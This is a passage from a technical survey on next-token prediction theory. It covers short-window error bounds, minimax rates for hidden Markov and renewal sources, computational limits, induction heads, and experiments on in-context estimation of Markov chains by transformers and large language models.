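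## Sources whose memory is longer than the context window

Many of the results so far assume that the next token depends on at most k earlier ones. Text has no such limit, since a name on the first page of a novel can determine a word on the last. A model with a context window of ℓ tokens therefore makes errors both because it must estimate probabilities from limited data and because it cannot use anything before the window. More training data reduces only the estimation error.

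### How much a short window loses

Let e(ℓ) be the expected KL divergence between the next-token distribution given the whole past and the distribution given only the last ℓ tokens. This is the excess loss of the best possible predictor with window ℓ, one that knows the source exactly. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, prove that

e(ℓ) ≤ I/ℓ,

where I is the mutual information between past and future. It equals the total amount by which knowing the past lowers the expected log loss on all future tokens.

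For a stationary source the proof is short. Suppose that a newcomer starts reading in the middle of an endless text and predicts each token from those read so far. After j tokens, the newcomer's expected loss exceeds that of a reader who knows the whole past by e(j). By the chain rule for mutual information,

e(0) + e(1) + e(2) + … = I.

More context never hurts an optimal predictor, so e(j) cannot increase with j. Each of the first ℓ terms is therefore at least e(ℓ), which gives ℓ·e(ℓ) ≤ I. Intuitively, if a predictor that sees only recent tokens predicts a token much worse than one that also sees the earlier past, that token carries information about the past, which helps predict later tokens. For non-stationary sources, the bound holds on average over positions.

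In a hidden Markov model, a first-order chain moves among S hidden states, and at each step the current state produces a token from its own distribution. The past affects the future only through the current hidden state, so I is at most log S. With 1,000 hidden states, I is at most 6.9 nats, so a window of 69 tokens is enough to bring the average error down to 0.1 nats.

The mixing time does not appear in this bound. For example, a source that repeats a fixed string of 1,000 random bits forever never mixes, but its only hidden state is the position in the string. Each bit gives at most 0.69 nats of information about the position, so a predictor that knows the string but not the position needs at least ten bits to find it. Twenty bits are almost always enough, and the error is then practically zero.

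For other sources the bound is nearly exact. Suppose each block of 69 bits consists of 59 random bits followed by a copy of the first ten. Every copied bit comes 59 places after its original, so a window of 58 tokens never contains the original. A predictor with this window loses log 2 nats on ten of every 69 tokens, or 0.100 nats per token on average. If the block boundaries are known, I averages 5.9 nats over the positions in a block, and the bound is 0.102. Sharan and colleagues use a source of this kind to show that no better bound holds in general. But for any one stationary source with finite I, the errors e(j) have a finite sum, so e(ℓ) eventually falls faster than 1/ℓ.

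### What the average conceals

In the copying example, the short-window predictor is optimal on 59 tokens of each block, but its window contains no information about the ten that depend on the distant past. Sharan and colleagues therefore read their theorem partly as a negative result about average loss, because a model can keep that loss low while ignoring all long-range structure. They suggest testing models at selected positions, or giving more weight to uncommon tokens than to words such as "the".

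A sufficiently low average loss does require long-range structure, because small errors per token add up over a sequence. Comparing the copied bits with their originals is enough to distinguish the short-window model's output from the source. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove a related general result for recurrent networks, which update a stored state after every token instead of rereading a window. When next-token loss is minimised over such networks, no test of bounded description length can distinguish the resulting model's next k tokens from those of a real document with the same beginning. The required network size is polynomial in k and does not depend on the document's length. Minimising average loss can therefore teach a model long-range structure, provided that the model can carry information forward and training gets close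 to the minimum.

Applying the bound I/ℓ to text requires a value of I, which Sharan and colleagues do not give. That value may be infinite, because I is the sum of the errors e(j) and diverges whenever e(j) falls no faster than 1/j. The bound is then vacuous.

A small I does not guarantee that the optimal predictor is simple. Sharan and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for some sources, storing everything in the past that matters for the future takes memory exponential in I.

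### Why counting cannot learn the window's table

The best predictor with window ℓ is a table with one row per context, and the obvious way to learn it is to count how often each token follows each context. For a window of 69 tokens, the table has about 10³²⁴ rows when V = 50,000 and 6 × 10²⁰ rows even when V = 2. The hidden Markov model that generates the data has S(S − 1) + S(V − 1) free probabilities, or 5.1 × 10⁷ for S = 1,000 and V = 50,000. Using a short window removes the need for long memory but discards the hidden-state structure that lets far fewer parameters describe the source.

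Sharan and colleagues prove that counting works on a single sequence from a hidden Markov model once the sequence has about V^(cℓ) tokens, for some constant c and a window ℓ of order (log S)/ε. At a randomly chosen position, the difference between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over tokens, is then at most √ε on average. They do not bound the KL error, because raw counts give unseen tokens probability zero. The theorem requires ε to exceed (log S)^(−1/4), which is about 0.6 for 1,000 hidden states, so it does not cover the error of 0.1 in the example.

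### The memory term

The compression argument from the section on minimax rates avoids choosing a window, because it averages predictions from windows of every length. To cover any stationary source, Han and colleagues add the cost of the tokens that each window leaves out:

Risk ≤ Redundancy/n + (1/n) Σₜ I(Xₙ₊₁; earlier tokens | last t tokens), with t running from 1 to n.

The second part is the memory term. Its t-th summand is the information about the next token that a window of t tokens misses. Each summand is at most e(t), so by the identity above, the whole memory term is at most I/n.

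For hidden Markov models with S hidden states, Han and colleagues derive the limit (log S)/n directly. Tokens before the window can affect the next token only through the hidden state at the start of the window. The t-th summand is therefore at most the information about that state that the next token adds to the window. Summed over t, these amounts cannot exceed the state's entropy, which is at most log S. With 1,000 hidden states and a billion tokens, the memory term is below 10⁻⁸ nats, but with a fixed window of 69 tokens it may be 0.1 nats however much data there is.

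The redundancy is the larger part. To bound it, Han and colleagues use the add-one rule twice, for the transitions between hidden states and for the tokens that each state produces. If the hidden states were visible, the earlier counting argument would limit how far any model could beat this rule on a given sequence. The states are not visible, so the predictor sums its probabilities over all possible hidden sequences. The ratio of two sums of positive numbers is at most the largest ratio of corresponding terms, so the same limit still holds. The result is a risk of order

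(S²/n) log(n/S²) + (SV/n) log(n/(SV)).

No method can do better by more than a constant factor if V ≥ S and n ≥ SV, or if n is at least a sufficiently high power of S. The lower bound again uses a lazy state, but here the state is hidden.

With S = 1,000, V = 50,000 and the constant set to one, this rate reaches 0.1 nats at about two billion tokens. Comparing that with 10³²⁴ rows shows how much a learner gains from knowing the form of the source.

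Text is unlikely to have so few hidden states. A state that stored only ten earlier words exactly would have 50,000¹⁰ possible values. The logarithm of that number is 108, so the memory term would still be negligible, and a window of 1,080 tokens would bring e(ℓ) down to 0.1 nats. But S² would be about 10⁹⁴, which would make the rate useless. A realistic theory needs hidden states with internal structure, so that the learner can use data about one state to learn about others. One example is the private function h, which stays fixed within a document in the model of Kong and colleagues.

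### Renewal processes

In a renewal process, each token is 0 or 1, and the waiting times between successive ones are independent draws from a single distribution μ. Han and colleagues give the example of an insurer who knows on which days a driver had accidents and must predict whether there will be one tomorrow. If τ days have passed since the last accident, the true probability is

μ(τ + 1)/[μ(τ + 1) + μ(τ + 2) + …].

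No fixed window is enough, because τ can be arbitrarily large. The process is a hidden Markov model with infinitely many states, one for each possible number of days until the next accident. The memory term is still at most log(n + 2)/n, because all states whose next accident falls after the end of the sequence produce the same observations within it.

The minimax risk is of order 1/√n. With the constant set to one, this is 0.001 nats for a million tokens, about ten times the value for a hidden Markov model with two hidden states and a vocabulary of two tokens. The rate is slower because of how many features of μ a sequence can contain. The waiting times 1, 2, …, m add up to about m²/2, so a sequence of length n can contain at most about √(2n) different waiting times. Csiszár and Shields found that the classical redundancy for these processes is of order √n, which is also 1/√n per token.

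For the lower bound, μ is uniform on an unknown set of about √n possible waiting times. With constant probability, the current wait has a length that has not occurred before. The data then do not determine whether an event is now impossible or has probability of order 1/√n, and hedging between the two adds about 1/√n nats to the loss.

Han and colleagues had no efficient algorithm that attains this rate, a problem that *Polynomial-Time Minimax Prediction for Stationary Renewal Processes* (2026) has since addressed. The lesson for language is that unlimited memory alone does little harm in these models, while an unlimited number of unknown probabilities changes the rate.

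### When the optimal rate is out of computational reach

The predictor that attains the hidden Markov rate sums over Sⁿ hidden sequences. Han and colleagues group the sequences that have the same transition and token counts, which reduces the running time to n raised to a power of order S² + SV. For two hidden states and two tokens, the running time is polynomial, but if the power is 8, a sequence of 1,000 tokens takes about 10²⁴ steps.

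They also give an algorithm that is efficient for all S and V. It treats the data as a Markov chain of order (log n)/(2 log V) and applies the add-one rule. Its risk is of order (log S)(log V)/log n, provided this quantity tends to zero. Halving the error therefore requires squaring the number of tokens.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, much of this loss is unavoidable. The hard sources use the noisy parities from the section on restricted model classes. A hidden chain repeatedly produces r random bits and then m further bits. Each further bit is the parity, odd or even, of a secret subset of the r bits, with a 5% chance of error. The hidden state needs to store only the m running parities, its place in the cycle and the current bit, so on the order of r·2ᵐ states are enough.

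Little data would identify the secret subsets, but the assumption is that finding them takes time nearly exponential in r. If r is of order log n × log log n, an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in n therefore cannot predict the m further bits. Its error on each of them is at least a constant. These bits make up a share m/(r + m) of the tokens, and m can be of order log S, so the average error is at least of order

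log S/(log n × log log n).

This requires S to be at least (log n)^(1+a) for some a > 0. The table shows the gap for S = 1,000, V = 2 and a trillion tokens, with all constants set to one.

| Predictor | Error, in nats |
|---|---|
| Best possible, with unlimited computation | 0.00001 |
| Lower limit for efficient algorithms on the hard sources | 0.08 |
| Efficient algorithm of Han and colleagues | 0.17 |

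Large vocabularies create a similar obstacle. If V is at least nᵃ for some a > 0, even a constant number of hidden states can keep the error of every efficient algorithm from tending to zero, assuming that certain random constraint problems are hard. Under the same type of assumption, Sharan and colleagues show that any algorithm whose running time is polynomial in V needs on the order of V^(c(log S)/ε) tokens, for some constant c > 0. Counting needs a number of tokens of the same form, so no efficient method does much better in the worst case.

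These barriers apply to any efficient method, including gradient descent on a transformer, but only for the hardest sources. One wrong bit reverses the answer to a parity, whereas a misspelt word rarely changes what comes next in a text. Sharan and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that sources which remain predictable when some tokens are corrupted may need an amount of data only polynomial in V, I and 1/ε. Han and Wu list two open questions: how models with the lowest training loss behave on sources that do not mix, and why large transformers trained on simple chains do not appear to learn spurious long-range dependence.

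### Four errors of an optimally trained transformer

*When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues, 2026) combines the error from a finite window with the errors from training. In its main model, a hidden chain of order k produces noisy observations, which may be continuous. A quantiser replaces each observation with the nearest of R grid points, which is at most u away. The transformer reads ℓ quantised observations at a time and learns from N independent windows.

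With high probability, the expected total variation distance between its prediction and the true distribution given the whole past is at most the sum of four terms.

| Source of error | Bound | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Finite memory | α^⌊ℓ/k⌋ | a longer window |
| Quantisation | (1 + 2ℓ/q) × Lu | a finer grid |
| Sample size | 2.4 √(RˡC/(qμN)), with l = ℓ | more training windows |
| Architecture and training | η/√2 | sharper attention and finer steps in the weights |

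Here q is the lowest density of any observation in any hidden state, L limits how abruptly the density changes, μ is the probability of the rarest grid cell under a reference distribution, and C is at least R log 2. The quantity η measures how far the trained network may be from the ideal table of predictions. Training is an exact search over a finite grid of weights by dynamic programming, not gradient descent.

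The memory term relies on filter stability. A filter is the distribution of the hidden state given the observations so far, and it is stable if the effect of a wrong starting guess fades. Cutting off the context amounts to starting the filter again with such a guess. For k = 1, the rate is

α = (1 − δ₁)(2 − δ₂),

where δ₁ is the smallest overlap between two rows of the hidden chain's transition matrix, and δ₂ is the smallest overlap between the observation distributions of two hidden states. An overlap of one means that the distributions are identical. For larger k, Akman and colleagues apply the same formula to non-overlapping blocks of k states. With α = ½, five blocks bring the memory term below 0.05.

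The formula can give far too loose a bound when observations are informative. Suppose the hidden chain has two states and switches with probability 0.01, so δ₁ = 0.02. Then α is below one only if δ₂ exceeds 0.98, meaning that observations reveal almost nothing about the state. If they reveal it almost perfectly, α is close to 1.96 and the bound is vacuous, even though a predictor then needs almost no context beyond the latest observation. The bound of Sharan and colleagues, combined with Pinsker's inequality, limits the total variation error for this source to 0.07 at a window of 69. Akman and colleagues also prove that the memory error vanishes for every stationary ergodic source as the window grows. The memory term in that result is √(e(ℓ)/2), with no general rate of decay.

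For text, the main difficulty is the sample-size term, which grows exponentially with the window length, as it does for a count table. The transformer in the proof is a lookup table. Its first ℓ layers copy the window into one position, and its last layer stores a separate answer for each possible window. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of only two tokens, bringing this term down to 0.1 takes more than 10²¹ training windows. The theorem also assumes that every token has positive probability in every hidden state. It shows that suitably trained transformers can approach the optimal prediction in the limit, but it does not explain how they could do so with a realistic amount of text.

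### Small experiments on hidden chains

Akman and colleagues tested how the loss depends on α with three hidden states and three possible observations. They tried six values from 0 to 1 for each of δ₁ and δ₂, and ran three trials per combination, each with 98 training examples. The experiment took 90 hours because dynamic programming requires a lot of computation even for tiny networks.

| Sources | Average test loss, in nats |
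|---|---|
| High α (small overlaps) | 2.84 |
| High α, without one outlier | 2.42 |
| Low α (large overlaps) | 1.26 |
| Uniform guess | 1.10 |

They interpret the lower loss at low α as a sign that stability helps transformers. This is doubtful because both groups did worse than a uniform guess. The sources with low α are also close to pure noise. Even a predictor that knew the current hidden state would have a loss between 1.04 and 1.10 nats on them, so a model can come near the optimum without using its context. The lowest loss occurred when both overlaps were zero. The source is then a deterministic cycle and α is 2, where the theoretical bound is vacuous.

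The high losses probably come from confident mistakes after training on few examples, not from the finite window. A further test with both overlaps at one third also suggests this. With one to four permitted values per weight, the test loss stayed within 0.02 of 1.12 nats, about the loss of a uniform guess, and it fell only with five values. At this scale, the coarse weights and small samples hide any effect of memory, so the experiments neither confirm nor refute the predicted decay.

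## Estimating an unseen chain from the prompt

In most of the settings so far, a model learned about a source from that source's own data and stored what it learned in its weights. A language model must also continue sequences from sources absent from its training data. Its weights are then fixed, so it can estimate the transition probabilities only from the prompt, the tokens it has already read. This is called in-context estimation. To study it, researchers draw a new random transition matrix for each training sequence and test the trained model on sequences from matrices not used in training.

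### What the prompt limits and what training limits

Suppose that every row of every matrix is an independent draw from the uniform Dirichlet distribution, under which all lists of V probabilities are equally likely. The best predictor averages the next-token distribution over all matrices and gives more weight to those that explain the prompt well. For this prior, the average is the add-one estimator of the opening section with counts from the prompt, apart from a negligible correction for the first token. Let Q_B be this Bayes predictor, P the true row of the matrix, and Q the prediction of a trained transformer. Averaged over chains and prompts,

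E[KL(P ‖ Q)] = E[KL(P ‖ Q_B)] + E[KL(Q_B ‖ Q)].

The two terms add up exactly because the next token after a given prompt, averaged over the chains that could have produced it, has distribution Q_B. The term E[KL(P ‖ Q_B)] is the error of the best possible method. It falls as the prompt gets longer, but training does not reduce it. The term E[KL(Q_B ‖ Q)] measures how far the transformer is from that method, and it depends on the network and the number of chains in its training data.

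A short calculation gives the size of the prompt term. In a prompt of T tokens, token c occurs about Tπ(c) times, so estimating the V − 1 free probabilities in its row leaves an error of about (V − 1)/(2Tπ(c)). The prompt ends in c with probability π(c), and summing over all tokens gives

V(V − 1)/(2T).

For V = 3 and T = 100, this is 0.03 nats. For chains of order k, the formula becomes Vᵏ(V − 1)/(2T). It lacks the logarithm in the minimax rate because chains with a lazy state are too rare under this prior to affect the average. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the formula stays above the loss of a uniform guess until the prompt has more than 10⁸ tokens. No method could therefore estimate an arbitrary chain on a full vocabulary from a prompt, so experiments use small vocabularies or chains with more structure.

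### The induction head

Transformers can compute such an estimate with an induction head, a pair of attention steps that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and raises the probability of the tokens that followed them. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) construct one with two attention layers, one head in each, and no feed-forward networks. The first layer copies the previous token to each position, as in Kong and colleagues' transformer. The second layer puts nearly all its weight on positions whose copied token matches the current one. Averaging the tokens at those positions gives the frequency with which each token followed the current one.

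For the fifteen tokens in the opening section, the head's estimate for b is 3/11, or 0.273. A single layer can't compute this estimate, because attention would have to select each token based on the token before it, and without the copying step a position holds no information about its predecessor.

The construction has two gaps. It produces the raw estimate instead of the add-one estimate, and it outputs probabilities, whereas a standard transformer outputs logits, which would have to be the logarithms of those probabilities. Edelman and colleagues report that, in practice, substituting a linear function of the frequencies for the logarithms brings the loss close to the Bayes optimum.

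### Partial matches as smoothing

For longer contexts, exact matches soon become too rare for raw counting. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, extend the construction to order k and show that the same circuit can also smooth its estimates. The first layer now has k heads, which copy the tokens one to k places back. The second layer has a single head, which counts at how many of the k places an earlier context agrees with the current one. If this number is m(s) for the context before position s, the token there gets weight exp(βm(s)). The prediction for token x is

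Q(x) = (e^κ/V + Wₓ)/(e^κ + W),

where W is the total weight of all earlier positions that have a full context, and Wₓ is the part of it at positions that hold x.

β sets how strictly contexts must match, like the bandwidth in Kong and colleagues' construction. A very large β gives the raw estimate, while a moderate one also uses partial matches. For k = 1 and e^β = 5, the estimated probability of b from the fifteen tokens is 15/58, or 0.259, which lies between the 0.273 from exact matches and 0.214, the share of b among all tokens after the first.

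For k = 2, V = 5 and a prompt of 64 tokens, each two-token context has occurred only about 2.4 times on average. D'Angelo and colleagues derive the β for which partial matches add about as much to each count, on average, as add-one smoothing would. In this example, e^β is 7.7. If all contexts are about equally frequent, exact matches receive 43% of the weight, contexts that match in one of the two positions receive 45%, and all others receive 12%. At 1,000 tokens, e^β rises to 83, so the estimate relies much more on exact matches.

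The term with κ requires a beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that many models place before every text. The second layer can always put a fixed weight on this marker, which contributes equally to all V tokens. With κ = kβ + log(αV), the formula approaches the add-α estimator as β grows. This estimator adds α to each count. When α = 1, it is the Bayes predictor for the uniform prior, known as the add-one estimator, so a transformer with this marker can approximate that predictor arbitrarily well.

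D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers for a million steps on second-order chains over five tokens, with and without the marker. They drew the chains from two priors. The first drew all 25 rows of the transition matrix independently. Models trained without the marker spread their attention over partial matches, while those trained with it attended to exact matches and the marker. Both came close to the Bayes predictor. The second prior drew the rows for pairs with the same latest token around a common row, so data about one pair helped predict what followed the others. Under this prior, the models used partial matches even when the marker was available, and they clearly outperformed every add-α estimator tested. They gave more weight to a match in the latest token than to one in the older token, as the prior would suggest.

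Under the second prior, a version of the circuit with only two trainable numbers, one β for each place, did as well as the fully trained networks. This is strong evidence that soft matching explains the networks' predictions. It is less clear how close the networks came to the best possible prediction, because the Bayes predictor has no simple formula under this prior and the comparison used only add-α estimators.

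### How training reaches the circuit

Training does not necessarily find an estimator that a transformer can represent. Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random chains over two or three tokens and compared their predictions with those of several simple rules. The models began with uniform predictions, then moved quickly to the unigram rule, which predicts each token by its frequency in the prompt, and stayed near it for a long time. The loss then dropped rapidly for a second time as the models reached the bigram rule, which uses the transition counts, and came close to the Bayes optimum. By then, the first layer attended to the previous token and the second to tokens that had followed the current one, as in the construction. In one-layer models, the loss never dropped a second time.

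With two tokens and long prompts, the average loss is 0.693 nats for a uniform guess, 0.564 for the unigram rule and 0.480 for the bigram rule. The unigram rule is an attractive intermediate stage because it achieves about 60% of the possible improvement and does not require combining computations across layers. It also appears to make models slower to learn the bigram rule. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains whose token frequencies carried no information, the models learned the bigram rule much faster, even when tested on the original chains.

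In a further experiment on second-order chains with 200-token prompts, models with three heads per layer passed through four stages of prediction during training: uniform, unigram, bigram and trigram. Models with one head per layer stopped at bigrams. This fits the construction of D'Angelo and colleagues, in which the first layer needs one head for each token of context.

The existing proof that gradient descent finds the solution covers a much simpler model. Edelman and colleagues remove the softmax and keep only a matrix that compares tokens, in place of the second layer, and one weight for each distance between positions, in place of the first. For two tokens, the first gradient step raises the matrix's diagonal entries about four times as much as the others, so matching tokens begin to count for more. The distance weights are not yet useful after this step and mostly favour the current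 position, which is the unigram solution. The weight for one position back becomes the largest only in the second step, when the matrix already favours matches.

With suitable learning rates and weight decay, two steps are enough to reach the bigram solution. The proof uses a margin loss instead of log loss and replaces the random chains with especially informative ones in the second step. It therefore explains the order in which the parts form but gives no sample complexity for a standard transformer. D'Angelo and colleagues also leave open which values of β and κ minimise the expected loss, even within their own construction.

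### How many chains training needs

If training reuses a limited number of chains, J, the best strategy on the training data is instead to memorise all J matrices and infer which one produced the prompt. Compared with knowing the chain in advance, this adds at most log J nats to the loss over the whole sequence, or 9.2 nats for J = 10,000. The resulting model is nearly optimal on the training chains, but its predictions are useless on other chains.

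Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, varied J from 1 to 10,000 and the network's width from 8 to 512. Their chains had 30 tokens and came from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1, which puts most of each row on a few tokens. Each of the two-layer models trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 500 sequences of 1,000 tokens. Three outcomes occurred:

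| Training chains | Width | Outcome on new chains | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| few | large | poor, because the model memorises the training chains | uniform over the prompt |
| many | up to 32 | poor, as on the training chains | mostly uniform |
| many | larger | the model estimates the new chain from the prompt | induction pattern |

Training loss alone would favour memorising even with 10,000 chains. Under this prior, the first prediction after each token adds an average of 1.72 nats to the Bayes predictor's loss, so a sequence containing all 30 tokens adds more than 50 nats, compared with 9.2 for the memorising model. But 10,000 matrices have 8.7 million free probabilities, and a two-layer network of width 128 has only about 400,000 weights. Limited capacity and training time are therefore a likely reason why a diverse set of chains leads to estimation.

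Relabelling the tokens of a single chain can also provide the diversity. Lepage and colleagues trained models on one chain but gave its tokens new random labels in every sequence. These models did about as well on new chains as models trained on a new matrix each time. There are 30! ways to label the tokens, far too many to memorise.

The in-sample bound for finite classes can be used to estimate how many training chains are enough. Averaged over random matrices, fresh training sequences are independent draws from one source, whose next-token distribution is Q_B. This source isn't a Markov chain of any fixed order, because every earlier token carries information about the matrix. The bound still applies because its proof allows any dependence on the past. If some setting of the weights reproduces Q_B, the bound limits the error relative to Q_B at the training prompts. For the network of width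 128 with 16-bit weights, log|F| is about 4.4 million. On prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, logits between −4.6 and 4.6 are enough to express Q_B for this prior. With these values and the experiment's 5 million fresh sequences, the bound is 0.036 nats.

However, the guarantee is much weaker for new chains, which are the ones that matter here. The joint-KL theorem of Xu and colleagues, from the section on restricted classes, bounds the average error per token on fresh sequences by a term proportional to log|F|/N. In the same example, the bound is about 45 nats with the unknown constant set to one, so it is vacuous. If only J different matrices occur, J replaces N, and further sequences from the same matrices do not improve the guarantee. In both the theory and the experiments, the relevant sample size is the number of different chains, but the theory greatly overestimates how many are necessary.

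Earlier bounds on pre-training need other assumptions. Zekri and colleagues cite a 2023 bound by Zhang and others, who take a Bayesian view, treat the training data as a Markov chain and assume that no next-token probability falls below a fixed positive number. Random matrices violate this assumption because their entries can be arbitrarily small. The argument above does not need it because Q_B itself never gives a token a very small probability.

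### Chains unlike those in training

A model that has learned to estimate an unseen chain may still depend on details of its training chains. Lepage and colleagues trained models on chains with 30 distinct tokens and tested them on chains with more or fewer. Ordinary models, which learn one vector for each token, became less accurate on chains with fewer tokens and could not process more than 30. For other models, they gave the tokens new random orthogonal vectors in every sequence, so the model could compare tokens within a sequence but not recognise them from earlier ones. These models worked on chains with more than twice as many tokens as in training and were slightly worse than the Bayes estimator.

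The flexible models were also more accurate than the ordinary models when the rows of the test chains were less concentrated than in training, though slightly less accurate when the concentration matched. They used more computation, with four layers instead of two and twice as many training steps. A predictor that has learned the right prior for one family of chains will do worse on another, so the ordinary models' larger errors on unfamiliar chains don't necessarily mean that training failed.

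The same applies to the order of the chain. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers on a mixture of first-order and third-order chains. Every first-order chain is also a third-order chain whose transition probabilities don't depend on the two older tokens, so a prompt from a first-order chain is compatible with both orders. On new prompts of 300 tokens, the models used first-order counts for first-order chains and third-order counts for third-order chains.

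The Bayes predictor behaves in the same way. It weights each order s by the probability of the prompt under that order, whose logarithm is approximately

(log-likelihood of the best order-s table) − (Vˢ(V − 1)/2) log T.

The subtracted term is the total extra loss from estimating the table from the prompt, and it grows by the Vˢ(V − 1)/(2T) per token given above. For V = 3 and T = 300, it is 17 nats for order one and 154 for order three. The second figure is too high, since each of the 27 contexts occurs only about 11 times, but the extra loss is still much larger than for order one. If the source is first-order, the larger table fits only slightly better, so the smaller one scores higher. If the source depends on the older tokens, the larger table's advantage in fit grows in proportion to T and eventually exceeds the subtracted term, which grows like log T.

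Deora and colleagues describe this as a preference for simpler explanations, but the models acquire it from the mixture of orders in training. Transformers trained only on third-order chains did not switch to first-order counts when the prompt came from a first-order chain. Models trained on orders one and three used third-order counts on fourth-order prompts and did not settle on a single rule for second-order prompts. These results are what one would expect from a predictor that has learned which orders occur in training.

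### Testing the Bayesian account

Many estimators give similar predictions once the counts are large, so close agreement with Q_B on one family of chains could have several explanations. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) use sources where observations in one context also help prediction in others. They compute the Bayes predictor numerically and check whether transformers match it. This report gives the paper's losses in nats.

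In one family, each of 16 tokens stands for a pair of states, one from a two-state chain and one from an independent eight-state chain. The assignment of tokens to pairs changes from sequence to sequence, so the model has to infer it from the prompt. A general chain on 16 tokens has 240 free probabilities, while the two small chains together have 58. After 1,024 tokens, the errors were as follows:

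| Predictor | Error, in nats |
|---|---|
| Two-layer transformers, two runs | 0.099 and 0.093 |
| Bayes predictor that ignores the pairs | 0.086 |
| Eight-layer transformers, two runs | 0.028 and 0.028 |
| Bayes predictor that knows about the pairs | 0.026 |

Dividing the number of free probabilities by 2T gives 0.028 nats for the structured source, which is close to the exact value. For the general chain it gives 0.117 nats, which is too high because a typical transition occurs only about four times.

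The comparison separates the two sample sizes. All the transformers read the same number of tokens, yet their distance from the structured Bayes predictor fell from about 0.07 nats to under 0.002. The eight-layer models had trained on four times as many sequences, but they also differed in size and training schedule, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the extra data contributed.

Feder and Urbanke also ask whether the Bayes predictor can forecast what a transformer will do in situations other than ordinary testing:

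| Test | Bayesian value, in nats | Transformer, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Loss saved over 256 coin flips by training on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 only, instead of all biases | 1.587 | 1.589 |
| Error after 1,024 tokens from a source outside the training family | 1.594 | 1.600 |
| Extra error at token 1,024 when both chains of a pair change at token 256 | 0.239 | 0.243 |
| Loss saved at token 64 by using the order of the tokens as well as their frequencies | 0.182 | 0.182 |

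The most informative case is the source outside the family. The transformer had been trained on 64 tokens that stood for pairs of states from two independent eight-state chains, always with the same assignment. Feder and Urbanke then shuffled the 64 labels, so that the two members of each apparent pair were no longer independent. For a predictor that assumes independence, the error levels off at 1.55 nats as the prompt grows. The transformer's error levelled off too, although a predictor using plain transition counts would eventually have learned the new chain. A longer prompt therefore doesn't make up for training on the wrong kind of source.

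The evidence for a change in the source is weaker. The predicted value of 0.239 is twice the extra error when only one of the two chains changes, and any predictor that handles the two chains separately and in the same way would show this doubling. But the transformer also passed a stricter test, since its error stayed close to the Bayes predictor's before and after the change.

Transformers also predicted well after a token that was new in the prompt. In one family, all rows of the transition matrix were variations on a common distribution, so transitions from other tokens were informative. The transformers' improvement in loss over a uniform guess was within about 0.01 nats of the Bayes predictor's. In a family without a common distribution, the transformers correctly predicted almost uniformly.

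These results make it hard to explain the models as simple counters. Feder and Urbanke acknowledge that the results do not show that the networks carry out Bayesian calculations internally, since other methods could produce a matching loss. The largest network had 26 million weights and the largest vocabulary 64 tokens.

### Language models prompted with Markov chains

Large language models are trained mostly on text, so no experimenter chose their prior over chains. Researchers can still put a sequence from a known chain in the prompt and compare the model's next-token probabilities with the true ones. Zekri and colleagues did this for Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B. They wrote the states as numbers, adding commas where needed to make each state a separate token.

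They also prove a bound for this setting. The error is the total variation distance between true and predicted next-token distributions, averaged over all positions in the prompt. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected value is at most

D + A √(t log(2/δ)/T).

Here D is the smallest possible sum of a hypothetical model's error on the prompt and its distance from the language model, where the hypothetical model is trained on Markov chains. The number t measures mixing, and A is the constant from the pre-training bound without its factor for dependence. The bound for the prompt suggests that the error falls like 1/√T and that slowly mixing chains are harder to learn.

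On a random three-state chain, the errors of Mistral and Gemma stayed close to the 1/√T curve, but those of the Llama 2 models did not. Zekri and colleagues suggest that older, weaker models do poorly on chains they have not seen. Since the chain was new to all four models, the difference must come from what they had learned about estimation in general.

The agreement for Mistral and Gemma is good evidence that these models estimate transition probabilities, but only weak evidence for the theorem, because the error from counting transitions falls at the same rate. For three equally likely successors, the expected total variation error of the estimate from raw counts is about 1/√T after T tokens, or 0.1 after 100. This is consistent with a KL error that falls like 1/T, because KL divergence is proportional to the square of the total variation distance when errors are small.

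The theorem can't explain the decay, for two reasons. First, it gives no rate for D, so the total need not fall. Second, t refers to the chain of growing prompts, not to the three-state chain. Until the context window is full, every prompt contains its first token, so two prompts that began differently remain different. For prompts shorter than the window, t is therefore larger than T and the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible total variation distance.

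The experiments instead vary the mixing time of the three-state chain, with Mistral as the model. Slower chains had larger errors at first, but beyond about 20 tokens the error followed the 1/√T curve. The factor √t, taken literally, would apply at every length, so the measurements fit better with the results in the section on mixing, where slow mixing delays learning until the chain has visited its states often enough.

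Theory and measurement also seem to disagree on how the error depends on the number of states. Gemma was about as accurate as counting with three states and clearly more accurate with 700. Zekri and colleagues attribute the difference to the bounds, which contain √(log V) for the language model and √V for counting. But an arbitrary chain on 700 states has 489,300 free probabilities, and no method can learn them from a prompt of a few thousand tokens. The logarithm appears only in the second term of the language model's bound and doesn't limit D.

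The choice of chain is a better explanation. The 700 states came from rounding the values of a Brownian motion, a random path that moves in small steps, to a grid. Nearby states have similar transitions, so a predictor that uses this similarity needs to estimate little more than the typical size of a step. Counting estimates each state's transitions separately. Gemma has probably learned from number sequences in its training data that the next value tends to be close to the last one, which would give it the same advantage as the transformers that learned shared structure in Feder and Urbanke's experiments. A fairer comparison would use an estimator that pools the steps from all states.

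Larger models also estimate chains better. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) tested Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on sequences from random chains over the digits 0 to 9. The larger models' predictions had a lower KL divergence from the true transition probabilities. The prompt contains the same information about the chain regardless of model size, so the improvement must come from a better estimation method or a more suitable prior.

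## Training on one fixed chain and on real text: predicted and measured learning curves

When one fixed chain produces all the training sequences, a model has to store the transition probabilities in its weights. The earlier bounds mostly assume that training finds a model that fits the data about as well as the true source does. The exact search of Akman and colleagues is guaranteed to find such a model, but gradient descent is not, and it fails on some very simple chains.

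### Stuck at the token frequencies

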